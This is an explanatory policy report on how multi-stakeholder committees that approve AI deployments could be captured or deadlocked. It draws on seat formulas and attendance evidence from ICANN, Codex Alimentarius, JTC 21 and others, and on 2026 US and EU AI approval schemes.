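# Capture and deadlock in multi-stakeholder bodies that decide on AI deployments

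## Multi-stakeholder bodies and the approval of AI systems

An AI approval committee decides whether a developer may deploy a particular AI system. The developer applies with test results and other documents, and the committee approves the system, rejects it, or approves it with conditions, such as a limit on who may use it. Some proposals would make this committee a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, governments, experts and civil society take part in decisions as separate groups. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business that advocate for consumers, workers, rights or other public interests.

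Such a committee could end up serving one of its groups, or it could fail to decide. Capture occurs when a body's decisions steadily shift towards one interest and away from its public purpose. For example, a committee might approve nearly every application because the companies on it wrote the tests. Capture becomes visible only over a series of decisions, so outsiders may notice it late. Deadlock occurs when no option can get the support that the rules require, such as when a decision needs eight votes but six of twelve members want to refuse a system and the other six want to allow it with conditions.

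The threshold is the number or share of votes needed to adopt a decision, here eight out of twelve. With that threshold, any five members acting together can block a proposal. The quorum is the number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid. If the quorum is nine, four members can prevent a vote by staying away. The default outcome is what takes effect if the body reaches no decision. If an application counts as approved after 60 days without a vote, the applicant's allies on the committee can get it approved by stalling.

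### ICANN, Codex and the standards bodies

Multi-stakeholder bodies have ruled on few AI systems, mostly for cities, police forces and single companies. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older bodies in other fields.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It decides which generic endings exist, such as .com and .shop, and sets rules for the registries that run them and the registrars that sell names under them. Policy for these endings starts in a council with two houses, whose votes are counted separately. Registries and registrars fill one house, and business and non-commercial users fill the other. A board with sixteen voting directors then adopts or rejects the result. Governments sit on an advisory committee, which can formally advise the board but has no vote on it. ICANN's policies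 are not law, but registries and registrars sign contracts that oblige them to comply, and a registry cannot run an ending without one.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards, such as limits on pesticide residues in fruit. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, both United Nations agencies, set it up in 1963. Only its members, which are governments and the European Union, can vote. Everyone else is an observer, who may speak and submit papers. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, over 160 international non-governmental organisations, from industry and consumer groups alike, can take part as observers, while delegations nominated by governments make the final decisions. Codex is therefore an intergovernmental body and only loosely a multi-stakeholder one. Countries may ignore its standards,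 but World Trade Organization rules presume that food safety measures conforming to Codex are lawful, while a country with stricter limits may have to justify them scientifically.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards for almost everything industry makes, and they run a joint committee on AI. Their voting members are national standards bodies, one per country. Experts, many of them company employees, draft the standards in working groups. Outside organisations can join as liaisons and comment without voting. Both bodies aim for consensus, which in standards work means general but not necessarily unanimous agreement, without sustained opposition from an important interest. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

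CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards committees, work in much the same way, with national standards bodies casting weighted votes. European groups for consumers, trade unions, the environment and small firms take part without a vote. The standards can have a stronger legal effect here, because those who follow a harmonised standard, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are presumed to comply with EU law. They are writing such standards for the EU's AI Act, and are running late.

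Existing multi-stakeholder bodies mostly make general rules, which takes them years. An ISO standard usually takes about three years. ICANN comes closest to approving products when it rules on applications for new domain endings. An AI approval committee would rule on a specific product while its developer waits to sell it. The scheme the US government set up in June 2026 gives officials at most 30 days with a new model before its developer shares it with other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out is longer than an entire product cycle.

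Members' interests also change when the decision is about a named product. A general rule applies to all companies, and they often disagree about it. When a committee decides whether one company's model may go on sale, that company's rivals on the committee gain from a refusal, and its business partners gain from approval.

The applicant builds the model and runs the tests, and the committee sees what the applicant shows it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes three ways this can go wrong: regulators may see the laboratory but only some of its tests, they may approve a model and never see the modified version, or they may see every test when the tests themselves miss the dangerous behaviour. Adding committee members would not help with any of these problems unless those members also got access.

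### Where AI approval stands in late 2026

In the United States, the federal government now examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before their general release, under a scheme that is formally voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the level at which the scheme covers a model and design the voluntary framework. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order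 expressly disclaims any licensing or permit requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Within weeks of the order, the government had restricted two companies' models. It barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government used export controls that covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the forced withdrawal to June 12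 and the models' return to July 1. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

The European Union has written its powers over AI into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, and the next covers high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers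 3%* (August 2026). The Commission holds these powers itself, so companies and civil society can lobby and comment but have no vote on whether a model stays on sale.

Bills before the US Congress, or on their way there, mostly follow the same pattern.

- A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
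- A bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and that Politico published in October, would bring in the courts. The government could block a model only by showing a judge an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act goes furthest. As Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI work, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced.
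- The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on transparency reports, independent audits and incident reports, with an emergency authority added, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers, looks to federal testing.

The closest proposal to a mixed committee is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July. Five federal officials would each pick one or more members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, some with ties to AI developers and some without. The board would decide by a majority of those present and voting, and members would have to stay out of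 votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". But the bill fixes no number of seats for any category and names none for civil society, so the Secretary could shape much of the board. The board would design evaluations and write best practices, but it would not approve AI systems. Developers would separately have to give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

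The California Legislature's bill SB 1047, an older precedent, would have created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Neither Washington nor Brussels is about to give deployment decisions to a multi-stakeholder committee. Civil society groups are not pressing for one either, at least in Congress. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", but did not ask for seats on a decision-making body (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

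### Proposals for approval, and the objections

Much of the debate about approving AI starts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to authorise a new drug before anyone can sell it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an "FDA-like" regime for AI to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell define the idea more strictly as approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The firm tests more carefully because it needs the approval, and the regulator can refuse on good grounds because it has the data. Drug companies have a further reason to behave well, since much of their profit comes from new drugs and they will soon apply again.

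Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits the drug-approval model badly. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability, whereas some of the harms from AI may be ones nobody has thought of. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete follow-up studies after approval. Companies had committed to 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI, and they expect better tests to close some of the gap.

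Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argued for licences at up to three stages (the computing cluster, training and deployment). He warned that machine learning expertise is in industry and universities, with little in government, and thought speed might be a regulator's most important attribute. Both points apply to a committee with reserved seats, because many of the people qualified for its expert seats will have worked for the applicants, and every extra group that has to agree is likely to add delay.

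*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) has the fullest plan for sharing decisions about AI systems. It proposes including seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. (An appendix lists regulators instead of international partners.) The groups' power would grow with a system's risk. They would be consulted on low-risk systems, deliberate on medium-risk ones in citizen panels and workshops, and share the decision on high-risk ones, with the power to veto.

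A score between 0 and 1, the Incident Severity Score, triggers the stronger measures. Above 0.6, a "model safety committee" could demand an impact assessment, with 15 to 30 days of consultation, or changes to the design. Above 0.8 it could suspend deployment for a time. The groups differ in how much they count towards the score. Group *k* first gets a value

u_k = α_k · log p_k + β_k · expertise_k + γ_k · impact_k

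where p_k measures how well the fitted risk model agrees with the group's own view, and the other two terms stand for its technical knowledge and for how hard the system would hit it. Its weight is then e^(u_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all seven groups. The paper sets α at 1, lets β run from 0.5 to 1.5, and lets γ run from 0.8 to 2.0, with the top values for affected communities.

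The choice of coefficients matters a lot because the weights depend on them exponentially. If two groups are alike in every respect, each with an expertise score of 1, but one has a β of 1.5 and the other 0.5, the first gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second. Sahoo and Chhawacharia give no procedure for choosing values within the ranges, so a company that wanted to capture this committee might do better to influence the coefficients than the votes.

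The vetoes are also weaker than they look. The main text gives stakeholder groups "formal decision-making authority, including veto rights", but in the appendix on enforcement, the civil society veto amounts to a petition. Affected communities can ask for an independent review, after which the committee must reconsider and the deployer must show that it has reduced the risk. The committee can still approve the system. This matters for deadlock because any one of seven groups could stop a system with a real veto, but could only delay it with a right to a second hearing. If talks fail to settle a conflict, the plan defaults to the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. That avoids deadlock by letting one group decide, but Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that it is unclear how to identify that group's legitimate representatives. They also list preventing capture by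 well-organised or well-resourced actors as an open problem.

Critics of licensing think the problem has no good solution. The Cato Institute predicts that giving an agency power over releases "will likely lead to regulatory capture, politicization, and legal uncertainty". It cites the summer of 2026, when, by its account, the government justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the suspicion that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary scheme as a de facto approval regime.

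These episodes are decent evidence of politicisation, although the government's motive remains a guess. They are much weaker evidence of capture by industry, since in both cases the government acted against a company's wishes. Cato itself considers the improvised system worse in some ways than a formal one, which would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, and it wants Congress to write the rules. Both episodes also involve a government acting alone. A supporter of multi-stakeholder committees could reply that an administration with a grudge would find it harder to win over companies, experts and civil society groups than to issue an order. That is plausible, provided the administration does not also choose the committee's other members.

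## How seats are allocated and who fills them

A seat formula determines which groups can vote in a body and how many votes each has, but not who attends. A group with no staff may leave its seats empty, and a company with no seat may have an employee who fills another group's seat. Participation asymmetry, a lasting difference between groups in attendance, staff time or expertise, can therefore exist under any formula.

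### Five seat formulas

Each of Codex's 188 member countries has one vote, whatever its size, and the European Union votes in its members' place on some subjects. This prevents companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from outvoting governments. But each government picks its own delegation, and it may pick company employees.

CEN and CENELEC also vote by country. Before a European vote, each national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. The four European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers have a right under EU law to take part, but they cannot vote. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the annex that lists the criteria for them.

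This formula protects agreement within each country, but it favours organisations that can be present in many countries. A company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, as a former employee of the consumer organisation BEUC explained in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. A trade union confederation that wants votes, by contrast, has to persuade more than thirty national committees.

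ICANN divides votes on its policy council, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) Council, by type of stakeholder. The council has 20 voting members in two houses. In one house, registries have three votes, registrars have three, and a nominee of ICANN's nominating committee has one. In the other, commercial users have six votes, non-commercial users have six, and another nominee has one. Major decisions need support in both houses, so the larger house cannot outvote the companies that would have to carry out a policy, but the two houses can reach a stalemate.

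If each house counts for half, non-commercial users have about 23% of the voting weight (half of 6/13). Registries, registrars and commercial users together have about 66%. Civil society can vote here, unlike at Codex, but business has nearly three times as much weight.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, limits companies' voting power by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, so if more timber firms joined, they would dilute each other's votes without increasing the economic chamber's share. Within each chamber, half the votes go to members from richer countries and half to members from poorer ones.

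The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write US standards. Under its usual criteria, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or more than half on any other committee. The categories should include at least producers, users and a general interest. These limits stop producers from dominating a committee alone, and they work for committees of any size.

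The cap's effect depends on how a committee defines its categories, though. A bank that buys an AI model to assess loan applications counts as a user. A committee could therefore satisfy the cap with one-third AI developers, one-third corporate users and one-third everyone else, even though companies would hold two-thirds of the seats. Developers and corporate users disagree on many issues, such as who pays when a system fails, but both may want quick approvals.

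### Who attends Codex meetings

Codex publishes attendance lists for its meetings, so researchers can count participants. In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues studied Codex's guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels. They collected the food labelling committee's documents from 2016 to 2023 and counted the participants by type. The table compares their results with attendance at Codex's nutrition committee, whose work includes setting standards for baby foods.

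| Share of participants | Food labelling, 2016–2023 | Nutrition, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Country delegates from ministries other than health | 59.8% | 37.2% |
| Country delegates from industry | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Observers from industry | 84.2% | 70.8% |
| Observers from civil society | 12.2% | 13.8% |

Industry dominates among the observers, who cannot vote, but is a minority in the voting delegations of both committees. Health ministries are also a minority in those delegations, and at the nutrition committee they supplied fewer delegates (21.9%) than the food industry did. Civil society supplied 1.1%, or two to three people a year out of more than 200.

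The large share of other ministries is weak evidence of capture. Codex is meant to protect consumers' health and ensure fair trade in food, and ministries of agriculture and trade have a legitimate interest in the second task. They may well be more sympathetic to exporters than a health ministry, but we can't tell that from a head count. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the labelling study as part of its wider work on ultra-processed foods. Anyone can check the attendance against the public lists, though deciding which organisations count as industry takes some judgement.

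The register of observers was even more lopsided than the meetings. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that 140 of the 225 observers registered in 2018 represented industry and 13 represented public interests, a ratio of nearly eleven to one. (The paper gives the public-interest share as 10%, but it is about 6%.) Most of the rest were intergovernmental organisations. At the labelling committee's meeting in May 2019, however, 19 industry observers and seven public-interest ones spoke, a ratio of less than three to one. Public-interest groups seem to have concentrated on a meeting that mattered to them. That would be harder with an AI approval committee that ruled on dozens of systems a year, because a small organisation could not prepare properly for every one.

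Attendance by countries is also uneven. On average, only 68 of Codex's 189 members sent a delegation to the nutrition committee between 2015 and 2019. About 30 came from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income ones. At the labelling committee, high-income countries made up 47.9% of country representation. A country that doesn't attend nominally keeps its vote, but it takes no part in the drafting or in the consensus that Codex committees usually reach without voting.

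The nutrition committee met eleven times between 2009 and 2019 while revising its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for babies over six months. Of the 134 members that attended at least once, only 37 attended nine or more meetings. Nearly half of the African members attended fewer than three. Thirty of the 37 regular attendees had people from the private sector in their delegations, and business supplied more than half of the regulars' delegates. On average, business supplied 72.8% of France's delegation.

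The delegations with the most experience of the subject also had the most industry members. But across all Codex delegations and observers, public institutions outnumbered private interests every year, by 58% to 42% on average. Whether industry is the majority therefore depends on the meeting and the group being counted. Industry makes up most of the observers and much of the long-serving membership, while governments hold the votes and usually account for most of the people present.

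### Unequal influence at ICANN

ICANN reserves seats for different sectors. In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) surveyed 467 ICANN participants. They asked how much influence depended on characteristics such as a person's region, language or gender, whether this was a problem for ICANN, and how much confidence participants had in the organisation.

Large majorities of participants saw substantial inequalities, especially between parts of the world and between languages, and many were troubled by them. Women and participants from the Global South tended to see larger gaps, and to be more troubled by them, than men and participants from the Global North. These views persisted even though ICANN had been running programmes on underserved regions, languages and gender diversity since about 2012.

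The two houses do little about such inequalities. They balance registries against users, but a fluent English speaker from a rich country can fill a seat in either. The FSC's equal shares for richer and poorer countries address differences in wealth, but not in language. A seat for "affected communities" on an AI approval committee could have the same weakness if its holder always came from the same few capitals.

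Jongen and Scholte also found that people who worried about inequality had almost as much confidence in ICANN as people who did not, unless they worried about the dominance of particular regions or countries. Participants cared more about things such as whether ICANN was accountable and solved problems. The researchers infer that insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality, even when they favour it in principle. This seems right, so a committee's members cannot be relied on to correct an imbalance among themselves.

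The survey measures perceptions, which may exaggerate or understate real differences in influence. It also covers people who were taking part in ICANN, and those who had given up on it or could never afford to join might well have had less confidence in it. Its questions were about geography, language and social groups, so the results cannot settle whether registries and other businesses have too much power over ICANN's policies.

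### The dispute over JTC 21

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, has no public list of members that names their employers, so people disagree even about whether most of them work for business.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the committee's membership from online sources. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference pages, for a total of 143 names. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 were outside these groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

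The campaign group acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The European Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved. Euronews (2025) reported the 9% as civil society's share of JTC 21's members, but strictly it is its share of the people the search found.

In written answers in January 2025, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the Commission at first acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards and added that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation.

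About a year later, the European Commission gave a different picture in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman had asked how many members came from each sector, following a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission said it had no official statistics, but it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on March 14, 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It did not say how many people had answered or give a figure for each group. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the member list there does not give members' employers.

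Both figures could be accurate if business experts were less likely than others to answer the questionnaire. Suppose JTC 21 has exactly 200 experts, 110 (55%) of them from companies and consultancies. If 40% of those 110 reply and 50% of the other 90 do, the replies come from 44 business experts and 45 others, so the others make up just over half of respondents. Busy corporate experts may well be less inclined than trade unionists to fill in a form about diversity.

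A similar difference could have skewed Corporate Europe Observatory's count, if business members were easier to find than others. The group found 78 people from business and 65 others. It would have found the same numbers if business had only 98 of the 200 experts, just under half, and its search had found 80% of them and 64% of the others. Such a difference is plausible, because a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21. The group, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to list the committee online.

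The categories could explain the gap even if both counts had covered the same people. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on the questionnaire, but Corporate Europe Observatory would put the same person under consultancies. Its sample of 143 people included 65 from outside companies and consultancies. If the questionnaire counted all 65 as civil society, authorities, academics or independents, and also counted seven of the 24 consultants as independents, those groups would total 72, a majority. Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, raises a similar problem because it represents businesses but EU law groups it with the organisations for consumers, workers and the environment.

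The dates also differ, since the campaign group finished its work around the end of 2024 and the questionnaire went out in March. New members could have joined in between, but probably too few to change the make-up of a committee of 200 much.

Industry, including consultants, probably did have a majority on JTC 21 when Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The Commission thought so in January 2025, and the few national mirror committees that publish their membership look similar. By the campaign group's count, industry holds more than half the seats on the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society makes up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These national counts depend on how the group classified members, but not on LinkedIn. The make-up of the national committees arguably matters more than that of JTC 21, because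 the national bodies cast the votes.

The Commission's figure also doesn't show how well civil society is represented. "More than half" combines four groups with different interests, and civil society could be 9% of the committee under either count. A ministry's expert may want standards that local firms can afford, and an academic may mainly want standards that are technically sound. Neither necessarily represents the people whom an AI system screens for a job or a loan.

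A head count also doesn't show how active each member is. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Big companies can pay people to do the drafting, but some of the Annex III organisations are also heavily involved. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation chairs the inclusiveness task group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work. The leader of a working group has considerable say over when the group has reached consensus, so an organisation without a vote can still have real influence.

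The European Ombudsman's inquiry has not resolved the dispute. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the Ombudsman dated April 2026, lists the committee's composition among the complainant's unresolved concerns. The Ombudsman ended the inquiry on November 25 without finding maladministration and suggested more transparency, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). A list of members with their employers and main clients would settle most of the dispute.

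### People in the wrong category

Even with a complete list of members, someone would have to decide which interests each one represents. Consultants are the hardest to classify because their interests depend on their clients, whom they don't have to name. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on JTC 21, where speakers at meetings are identified only by name and country. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies also pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

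One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". That account is unverified, but the former BEUC employee said on the record that she had seen one company's expert defend a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation. The chair of such a meeting could easily mistake one company's view for broad international support. Under the consensus rule, apparent support matters as much as votes do, because the chair has to judge whether an important interest still objects.

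The label "NGO" can also hide a business interest. Codex sorts its observers into United Nations bodies, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, so a sugar producers' association and a public health charity both count as NGOs. Thow and colleagues report that the online working group Codex set up on front-of-pack labels in 2017 included 14 NGOs representing the food industry and four representing consumers or public health. Some consumer organisations also get money from industry, and whether researchers count them as civil society depends on whether they know about the funding.

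The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) puts trade associations and consultancies in its economic chamber, even when they are non-profit. A company therefore cannot gain votes in the social chamber just by setting up a non-profit association, though the FSC still has to find out who funds an applicant.

Company employees also sit on national delegations. Nine people from Coca-Cola attended the May 2019 labelling meeting, five of them as members of the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile, according to Thow and colleagues. A count of industry observers would have missed those five. At the nutrition committee, at least four delegations over five years each consisted of a single person from the food industry.

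A company can have an employee on a national delegation without controlling the delegation. Chile's government took a Coca-Cola employee to the 2019 meeting even though it had already introduced the "high in" warning labels that some delegates there opposed. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's, but they have to present the position their national committee agreed on. They can still exert subtle influence through how they present it. A JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a proposal without enthusiasm.

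People also move between categories. One participant in the nutrition committee's work on follow-up formula attended for a Russian industry association in 2016 and for the Russian government from 2017 to 2019. Another attended for the University of São Paulo in 2010, for the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation with food industry funding, from 2012 to 2014, and for the university again from 2015. An attendance list for any one year would show only the current affiliation, and a committee that checks only a candidate's present employer will miss ties that could matter. Excluding everyone with past industry ties would be a mistake, though, since people who know an industry well have often worked in it, and some leave because they disagree with it.

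On a small committee, a few such cases can change who can block a decision. Suppose the twelve-member committee with a threshold of eight votes has three seats each for companies, governments, experts and civil society. The three company members cannot block a proposal alone. If two of the three experts earn consulting fees from AI developers and vote with the companies, the five can block any proposal, although companies still formally hold a quarter of the seats.

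## Whether over-representation changes decisions

Industry outnumbers civil society at most of the bodies described so far, but a meeting full of company employees can still produce a rule that serves the public. Capture is much harder to prove than attendance, because researchers need to know what the body would have decided without industry pressure.

### How to test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show

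- what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- that the industry meant this to happen and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A rule that matches a company's wishes meets only part of this standard. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter's chapter in the book, lists other possible explanations for such a match, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

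Suppose an AI approval committee approves 18 of 20 systems, and the companies on it wanted all 20 approved. The committee has agreed with the companies 90% of the time. But if those 18 systems met its safety criteria and the other two did not, a committee that ignored the companies and applied only the criteria would have made the same decisions. Only cases where the companies want a different outcome from the one the criteria require can show which the committee follows, and here there are two. Even those cases cannot show this if the companies wrote the criteria.

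Some famous evidence of capture does not meet the standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to take the railways' view more and more. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof that the railways captured the commission, records only a prediction by a man who may have had an interest in the matter.

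The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss's own best candidate for a captured agency is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market, and they have doubts even about that. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but think false alarms are far more common. Their definition also requires intent, so it excludes a committee whose experts have come to share the companies' outlook without any lobbying, even though the committee's decisions could favor the companies just as much.

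The standard therefore suits accusations of capture better than precautions against it. A legislature can reasonably limit committee members' financial ties without first proving that someone has captured a similar committee. Proof of capture is also not enough to show that a body should be closed. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

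### Contested texts at Codex

Industry far outnumbered civil society on the Codex committees that wrote the follow-up formula standard and the front-of-pack labelling guidelines, so these texts are a reasonable place to look for industry influence. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* describes where three disputes over follow-up formula stood at the end of 2019.

The hardest-fought dispute was over cross-promotion, in which a company gives its follow-up formula a similar brand or label to its infant formula, so that one advertises the other. Health groups wanted the standard to prohibit it by name. The United States objected that Codex had not defined the term and that it could create trade barriers. In 2019 Codex's labelling committee agreed that there was no clear definition, and eleven delegations that had supported the prohibition accepted the term's removal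 "in the spirit of compromise". Industry's allies had prevailed on the term, but health groups kept much of the restriction because the nutrition committee still banned cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers on products for older infants.

The health side did better on sugar. The United States, Australia, New Zealand and several industry observers opposed a sentence that prohibited added sucrose and fructose. The committee kept the prohibition for products for young children and also limited other carbohydrates except lactose, but it allowed some sucrose and fructose "if needed" in products for older infants.

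The industry was divided on protein limits. Dairy producers wanted a high maximum, which would let manufacturers use more milk, while the main association of formula makers argued for a low minimum of 1.65 grams per 100 kilocalories. The committee chose a minimum of 1.8 and, for older infants, a maximum of 3.0, so neither group got what it wanted. It also required national or regional authorities to clinically evaluate lower-protein products. The formula makers had proposed the looser wording "scientifically substantiated", which could have let them rely on research they had paid for.

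These results do not look like those of an industry-controlled committee, but there is better evidence that industry influenced individual delegations. The study lists which delegations argued for health and which for commerce in the labelling dispute, and notes which included someone from industry. The totals below come from those lists and exclude Nepal and Tanzania, for which the study mentions only civil society delegates.

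| Delegations in the labelling dispute | Argued for health | Argued for commerce |
|---|---|---|
| At least one industry delegate | 6 | 15 |
| No industry delegate | 12 | 8 |

About 71% of the delegations with an industry member took the commercial side, compared with 40% of the others. The difference is substantial, but industry delegates may not have caused it. A country that exports milk powder has reason to favour trade whoever represents it, and it also has more companies that want to send someone. Following the same countries as industry members joined and left their delegations would be more informative. The eleven changes of position also show that delegations can change their position without industry members. Burkina Faso and Mali had only government ministries in their delegations when they gave up the term "cross-promotion".

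Researchers disagree about who won the dispute over the guidelines on front-of-pack labels that Codex adopted in 2021. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that corporations, rich countries and ministries other than health had disproportionate influence on the text. In *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025) call it an important victory for public health.

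Several provisions support the second view. The guidelines allow governments to make labels mandatory, which much of the food industry had resisted. The committee rejected a European Union proposal that labels be "objective and non-discriminatory", a phrase that opponents of warning labels could have used in trade disputes. It also made governments responsible for leading label design "in consultation with" companies and others, whereas an earlier draft had called for collaboration. However, the guidelines do not recommend warnings such as "high in sugar", and they contain no safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also let each country decide whether to exempt products such as sports drinks.

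Both sides had asked for flexibility, and the loosely worded text gave each of them something, so it is hard to say which side the result favored. The International Dairy Federation wanted general principles because detailed ones might have required warnings. Public health groups wanted governments to be free to introduce warnings without breaking an international standard.

Neither team's findings are conclusive. Shats and colleagues include staff of UNICEF, which took part in the negotiations on the public health side, so they are partly judging their own campaign. Boatwright and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the arguments they studied and the final text may seem unclear, partly because committee reports often do not name who supported what. One report recorded that 12 countries favoured warnings and 14 did not, without listing them. Shats and colleagues credit the result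 to health and consumer groups coordinating better as the negotiations went on. If they are right, a well-organised minority can partly make up for being outnumbered.

### Public comments and ICANN's decisions

ICANN asks for public comments before many of its decisions, which lets researchers compare what people asked for with what they got. Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, in *Public Participation in ICANN*, downloaded about 100,000 postings from ICANN's mailing lists and online forum, up to mid-2003. They found no strong correlation between the comments for or against a proposal and the board's decision. But they compared comments with outcomes in only four cases, so the number of postings makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

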